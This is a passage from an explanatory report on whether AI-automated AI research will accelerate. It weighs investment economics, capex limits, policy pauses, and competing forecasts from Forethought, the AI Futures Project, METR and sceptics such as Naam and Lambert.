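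Epoch AI's argument fails if people run out of uses for more AI. Computers became far cheaper throughout the twentieth century, and US spending on them rose to about 1% of GDP by 2000. That share fell after the dot-com crash, probably because most people and businesses already had the computers they needed. If AI stayed at the level of a good chatbot, its market could saturate in the same way, and further efficiency gains would mostly reduce the number of chips companies needed. Epoch AI expects AI's market to keep growing because AI will learn to do more kinds of human work.

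The incentive also depends on who keeps the savings. In the payback example, halving the cost of serving customers adds about $0.25 billion a month to profit if prices stay the same. If every rival has the same algorithm, competition may lower prices by the whole saving. Meta expects its Muse model to cost less than a tenth as much to run within a year and says this will allow it to make a profit, but that will happen only if prices fall more slowly than costs.

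### Copying and rivalry

Distillation, or training on a better model's outputs, shortens the lead that the payback calculation depends on. It also gives rivals much less reason to do larger training runs, since it mostly makes existing abilities cheaper. Followers may also need fewer experiments, but the evidence is mixed. MiniMax, a Chinese company, uses a larger share of its research compute for final training runs, as expected of a company that learns from others, but its competitor Z.ai does not.

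Copying has not yet taken much revenue from the leaders. China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. A model with a lower list price can also cost more to use. PitchBook (2026) estimates that a typical business task costs about $2.56 with Claude Opus 4.8 and $5.83 with the model that has the lowest list price, because that model fails more often. The leaders keep this advantage only while cheaper models are less reliable. Once a free model completes the task reliably, it limits what the leaders can charge, even if its developer earns nothing. Meta already prices Muse near or below cost, which it can afford because it makes its money from advertising.

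Rivalry can make companies invest even when they expect no profit. Suppose two equal companies can each spend $10 billion on a new model. If only one does, it gains $14 billion of profit and the other loses $12 billion. If both do, neither gains any customers and each loses the $10 billion it spent, which is still better than losing $12 billion. Each company therefore does better by investing whether or not the other does, so both invest.

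Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as taking a similar position, that automated AI research is the core of its business plan and that it will lose to rivals if it doesn't achieve this. A company that believes this could reasonably fund a training run that the table above lists as loss-making. Its investors might still refuse, because they can own shares in several competitors and gain nothing when those competitors spend money to take each other's customers.

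Governments can go further than private investors because they don't need customers. A state that regards AI as a matter of national security can pay for it out of taxes, as it pays for weapons. This could keep research going after private investors lose interest, but taxes come from the same economy as private investment.

### How long spending can keep tripling

The table shows how many years the four cloud companies' spending would take to reach a given share of world output, assuming that they spend $730 billion in 2026 and that a world economy of about $120 trillion grows 5% a year.

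| Yearly growth in spending | 2% of world output | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 1.1 years | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| 2.3-fold, enough to triple compute | 1.5 | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| 1.84-fold, the rise in the year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.1 | 3.8 | 5.0 |
| 1.37-fold | 4.5 | 7.9 | 10.5 |

These shares are approximate, because the total leaves out other companies and includes some spending unrelated to AI. Still, threefold growth would reach a tenth of world output before the end of 2029. Even if AI raised world economic growth to 30% a year, that would delay the date by only eight months.

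The last row matches Fitzgerald's forecast that the four companies will probably spend about $1 trillion in 2027, 37% more than in 2026. That increase would be far too small to triple the number of new chips each year. Such forecasts can be too low, though. In January 2026 the companies planned to spend about $640 billion that year, and by October their plans had risen by about $90 billion.

Spending does not have to stop at any fixed share of output. Epoch AI suggests that if AI could replace all human workers, the upper limit would be what businesses now pay in wages, about 60% of US GDP, because they could spend that money on compute instead. All computing hardware accounted for 0.6% of GDP when Epoch AI made the comparison. If spending tripled every year, even this hundredfold increase would take only a little over four years.

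Problems would start well below such a limit. An Arab News opinion piece, *The AI bubble's shaky math*, points out that data centres compete for savings with housing, clean energy and government borrowing, which pushes up interest rates. Higher rates then raise the cost of capital for every later training run. Cunningham and colleagues cite an unpublished paper on this limit, *Running out of GDP* by the economist Basil Halperin, for the possibility that productivity will grow too slowly to support continued investment in AI research.

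### Why better AI research has to pay off elsewhere

Google expects its servers to last about six years. If all the equipment bought in 2026 lasts that long and investors want 10% a year, the $730 billion has to earn about $168 billion a year after paying for electricity and staff. Another $1 trillion in 2027 would have to earn a further $230 billion a year. At their third-quarter rates, OpenAI and Anthropic together take in about $107 billion a year before costs. The cloud companies have other customers, but the gap is large, and it widens with each year of higher spending.

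Progress limited to AI research and other checkable work doesn't close this gap by itself, because it may give most businesses nothing new to buy. Coding has been an exception because it is both useful for AI research and a large market. In *Random thoughts while gazing at the misty AI Frontier*, Gil estimated in spring 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic each had revenue equal to about 0.1% of US GDP, so they still had plenty of room to grow. But to keep repaying investments that grow severalfold a year, AI would eventually have to raise output in industries where progress is harder to check.

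The evidence for that is still thin. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise output by 0.8% over the next three. A rise of that size across the world economy would be worth about $1 trillion a year, and the $398 billion needed to repay two years of spending by four companies would be about two-fifths of that. AI companies are unlikely to capture that much, because users keep a large part of the benefit. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a study which found that consumers value chatbots at much more than the companies earn from them.

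### Waiting periods and blocked training runs

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He would also let the government block risky training. The wait would not restrict sales, so a company could earn money from the new model in the meantime. If everyone waited, each model might also keep its lead for longer, giving its developer more time to recover the cost.

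A wait that delayed sales would cost more, especially if it applied to only one company. In the payback example with a 12-month lead and steady prices, a three-month delay for everyone lowers the gain from $2.6 billion to $2.3 billion. If only one company waits, its lead shrinks to nine months and it loses $0.9 billion. Companies therefore have a financial reason to want common rules. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic doesn't intend to slow down alone.

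Companies face a different risk if the government can block a model. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes a US Senate bill, not yet law, that would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. In the same example, a 20% chance of refusal would wipe out the expected profit. Blocking the final training run instead would probably save the company little, because it would already have spent most of the money on experiments. Clear rules set before the experiments begin would therefore deter less investment than an unpredictable decision at the end.

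## Forecasts and expert judgement

A forecast of the feedback loop needs values for the returns to research, the importance of experiments, the speed-up from full automation and the growth of compute. Researchers have measured some of these roughly and others not at all, so forecasters fill the gaps with judgement.

### Full automation on a fixed number of chips

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, simulates software progress after AI takes over all the research at a company whose compute stays the same. The company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that each think 30 times as fast, so research labour rises 900-fold. Three inputs largely determine what happens next:

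| Input | Range | Median | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-up of software progress at the start | 2 to 32 times | 8 | small surveys and a simple formula |
| Returns to research, allowing for experiments | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 | one historical estimate and a series of adjustments |
| Possible improvement before software reaches its ceiling | 10^6 to 10^16 times | 10^11 | comparison with human learning, mostly guesswork |

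The returns in the second row correspond to *r*(1−*a*) in the earlier formula, where *a* is the weight of experiments, so progress accelerates if they are above 1. Davidson and Houlden start with 1.4, an estimate from computer vision, and double it because better algorithms produce smarter AI researchers as well as more of them. They raise it to 4 to include improvements made after pretraining. Then they lower it to 3 because experimental compute stops growing, to 1.7 because researchers can't move to larger hardware, and to 1.2 because returns will probably have declined by 2030. Only the 1.4 comes from data on research effort and progress. If better algorithms produced more researchers but not smarter ones, the same steps would end at 0.6, and progress would slow down after the initial jump.

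To estimate the ceiling on software efficiency, they assume that training the first fully automated researcher takes 10^28 calculations. A human brain does roughly 10^24 in a lifetime of learning, so software could become about 10,000 times as efficient before it learned as efficiently as a person. They guess that better data and learning algorithms could multiply efficiency by a further 10^4 to 10^10. In the simulation, returns fall steadily to zero as software approaches the ceiling. At the median values, returns drop below 1 after software has become about 70 times as efficient, which is a sixth of the way to the ceiling on a logarithmic scale. Growth therefore accelerates until returns reach 1, is exponential only at that moment, and then slows.

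The first results column below gives the simulated chance that several years of AI progress at the recent pace would be compressed into a shorter time. For comparison, the last column is based on a constant pace after the initial jump. It uses Forethought's assumption that software accounts for half of recent progress, so making three years of overall AI progress through software alone requires six years' worth of software progress.

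| Outcome | Simulation | Constant pace after the jump |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years in one year | 57% | 60% |
| At least 10 years in one year | 18% | 17% |
| At least 3 years in four months | 41% | 21% |
| At least 10 years in four months | 12% | 0% |

The one-year results are almost the same in both columns, so they depend mainly on the guess about the initial speed-up. The feedback loop matters much more for the four-month results.

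Evidence for the initial speed-up includes a survey of five AI researchers, whose estimates for overall progress ranged from 2-fold to 20-fold. The geometric mean was 5, which corresponds to a 10-fold speed-up in software. When the same five estimated each source of the speed-up separately, the mean rose to 14. Davidson and Houlden chose a median of 8 for software, partly because they expect weaker AI systems to have already made many of the easy improvements.

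Chan and colleagues start from today's speed, without the initial jump. In their calculation, each doubling of efficiency takes 76% as long as the one before, and the pace of progress reaches ten times today's after about 17 months.

However, they also leave out compute for experiments. Including it means multiplying this calculation's λ of 1.40 by labour's weight in research. A weight of two-thirds reduces λ to 0.93, already below the β of 1.01. A weight of one-third reduces it to 0.47, and the first three doublings would take 4.5, 6.6 and 9.6 months. The same historical data therefore support either a rapid acceleration or a slowdown, depending on how much AI labour can achieve without more experiments.

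### Gradual automation and research judgement

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is best known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. *AI futures timelines and takeoff model Dec 2025 update* (2025) describes a more detailed model of how AI progresses from the present, as it speeds up coding and later research as a whole.

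The model also includes "research taste", meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. Better taste produces more progress from the same number of experiments, which leads to AI models with still better taste. This loop can accelerate by itself if taste improves fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of research. It did so in 38% of simulations that used the settings of Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors. Whether the loop accelerates depends on much the same quantity as τ, the rate at which experiments become more useful as algorithms improve, which nobody has measured.

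The group's dates have moved in both directions. In December 2025, its new model put full automation of coding 3 to 5 years later than the old one had, largely because the group now expected less help from AI before that point. Four months later, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because time horizons were growing faster than he had assumed. He also lowered the time horizon he thought full automation would require, at 80% reliability, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With a doubling time of four months, this change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

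METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticised this dependence on time horizons. One parameter in the AI Futures Model controls whether each doubling of the horizon is easier or harder than the last. Changing it can move the forecast for full coding automation from 2028 to 2049, and METR doubts that anyone can estimate it precisely. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead agreed in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that the method had "huge weaknesses", since it is unclear which horizon, if any, corresponds to full automation. They added forecasts based on how much AI speeds up coding and on AI companies' revenue.

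The latest and largest change came in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which responded to METR's assessment of Anthropic. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, then AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (2^0.8), which the group calculates is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. All its members now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. A company would then rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human team without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish member, gave that milestone only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

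One heavily redacted assessment of one company therefore moved the forecast by a year or more. If AI caused half of the acceleration instead of 80%, it would multiply the pace of progress by only about 1.4, and the lead over the scenario would shrink.

### If compute grows more slowly

Whitfill and colleagues instead assume there is no software loop, so the time horizon grows in proportion to compute. To test part of this, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Doubling training compute with the same algorithms made the horizon about 1.37 times as long. The relationship was fairly steady over a 10,000-fold range of compute, with some levelling off at the top.

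They then combined the past relationship between compute and time horizons with OpenAI's own spending forecasts, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. In the resulting projection, a one-month horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability the delay is seven years. Longer horizons are delayed more because more of the growth towards them happens after the slowdown. If extra compute also brings smaller and smaller gains, even a one-week horizon arrives seven years late instead of two.

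OpenAI's compute plans are also forecasts, and limits on chips and power could change them in either direction. The bigger uncertainty is whether time horizons will keep tracking compute. They now double almost twice as fast as over the longer record, but METR found that faster growth in training compute did not explain Anthropic's acceleration. Unless experimental compute explains it, something other than compute must have contributed, and AI's help with research is an obvious candidate.

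### What experts say

In a small METR pilot survey in 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that AI progress would become three times as fast by 2029. Among superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predictions, the median was 8%. METR's later assessment of Anthropic suggests that 8% was too low, although Anthropic is only one company and the faster pace may not last.

People at the leading companies tend to expect more. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that "the takeoff towards fully automated AI R&D is happening", according to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*. They can see evidence that outsiders can't, but they also work among colleagues who share their expectations. In *Where I stand on RSI* (recursive self-improvement, another name for the feedback loop), Lambert (2026) argues that the competitive culture of these companies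 and of San Francisco amplifies any concern about AI. He recalls that the main risks people debated in 2023 and 2024 did not arrive when forecasters expected.

Discussion has not brought technologists and economists much closer. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) reports that they remained far apart even when they had an incentive to find common ground. It suggests that they differ more in their starting beliefs than in their beliefs about AI.

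### The argument from diminishing returns

The futurist Ramez Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve AI and expects very rapid progress. But in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong as it is now to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' rough figures imply that less than a doubling would be enough. If their other inputs are kept the same, Naam's estimate implies that AI made research only 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive over a period in which Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain. So the disagreement is largely about how much AI currently helps researchers.

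Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, summarises Naam's reasons: AI can automate only short pieces of research, each gain in capability speeds up research less than the one before, and keeping up the pace takes exponentially more compute and money. In September, Naam also saw no sign of acceleration. METR's November assessment counts against that last point but not the others. Smith adds that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that progress is faster and that the price of each unit of progress is rising. Both can be true because companies have been spending much more.

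Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, supports the first reason with data from inside companies. At 80% reliability, time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measures on its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. His figures imply that the longest internal horizons are about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

Such short horizons may partly reflect impossible tasks, an objection Naam addresses. If nobody could complete 15% of the tasks, a model would have to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, which would make its horizon much shorter. But this doesn't explain why OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict. These data are good evidence that benchmark horizons overstate how much ordinary research AI can take over. They are weaker evidence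 about Anthropic, which hasn't published comparable figures.

Naam (2026) also doubts that more AI researchers would make up for these weaknesses. *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence* concludes that extra agents help solve many problems faster, but that their benefit on harder problems often shrinks quickly. This is close to Trammell's argument about a ceiling on the useful workforce. Naam acknowledges that there is little experimental data and that better ways of dividing up problems could change the result.

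### Friction and the choice of goals

Nathan Lambert, who writes about training language models, expects AI to become central to research but thinks friction will keep the gains from compounding. In *Lossy self-improvement* (March 2026), he predicted that progress would look more linear than exponential in retrospect.

Lambert's main example is that agents work best with a single score, while the best human researchers make many ideas work together. A company may want its model to write better code without becoming worse at mathematics or conversation. Lambert says over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1–3% of performance. A better score also may not make a model more useful or better at designing the next one.

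The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects AI to take over any task that someone can specify clearly, leaving people with the work between those tasks, which is hard to define but still essential. He points out that AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, yet they ship software only moderately faster. If the same happens in AI research, people could still limit its pace even after AI automates every listed task.

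In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) replies that AI research has good automatic measures of success, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, how quickly it learns a new video game and how many open mathematical problems it solves. He argues that improvements found on one measure often work elsewhere. For example, researchers invented the Transformer to improve translation, and it also worked for images. Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. He thinks that once AI is good at AI research, a single year could bring as much progress as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

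Patel's examples show that a general improvement can come from a narrow test, but not how often this happens, and Lambert objects that many improvements don't carry over. Patel also has to assume that AI can find the data for skills that are hard to check. He argues that improvements in pretraining data have come mostly from better filtering and artificial text, which require expertise only in machine learning. That makes automation plausible for pretraining, but it doesn't explain how a model would learn skills for which little useful data exists.

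### How earlier forecasts have done

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) extrapolated from the 39-minute horizon of o1, released in December 2024. With a doubling every 218 days, AI would reach a one-month horizon in the autumn of 2029. On that trend, the horizon would be about 6 hours in November 2026, when METR measured up to 27 hours, though on a newer and harder set of tasks. At the recent doubling time of 110 days, the one-month horizon would arrive around September 2027, before the slowdown in OpenAI's compute plans could delay it. Whitfill and colleagues' date of 2033 would require the doubling time to lengthen to more than two years.

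*AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred on most numerical measures. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that these measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they raised to about 75% in July 2026. At 65%, the scenario would reach automated coding in late 2027 and superintelligence in mid-2029. By November, however, the group considered AI to be contributing more to the pace of research than the scenario had predicted. These findings can both be true because the percentages summarize a collection of predictions, while the November assessment concerns only an estimate of AI's effect on progress at a single company.
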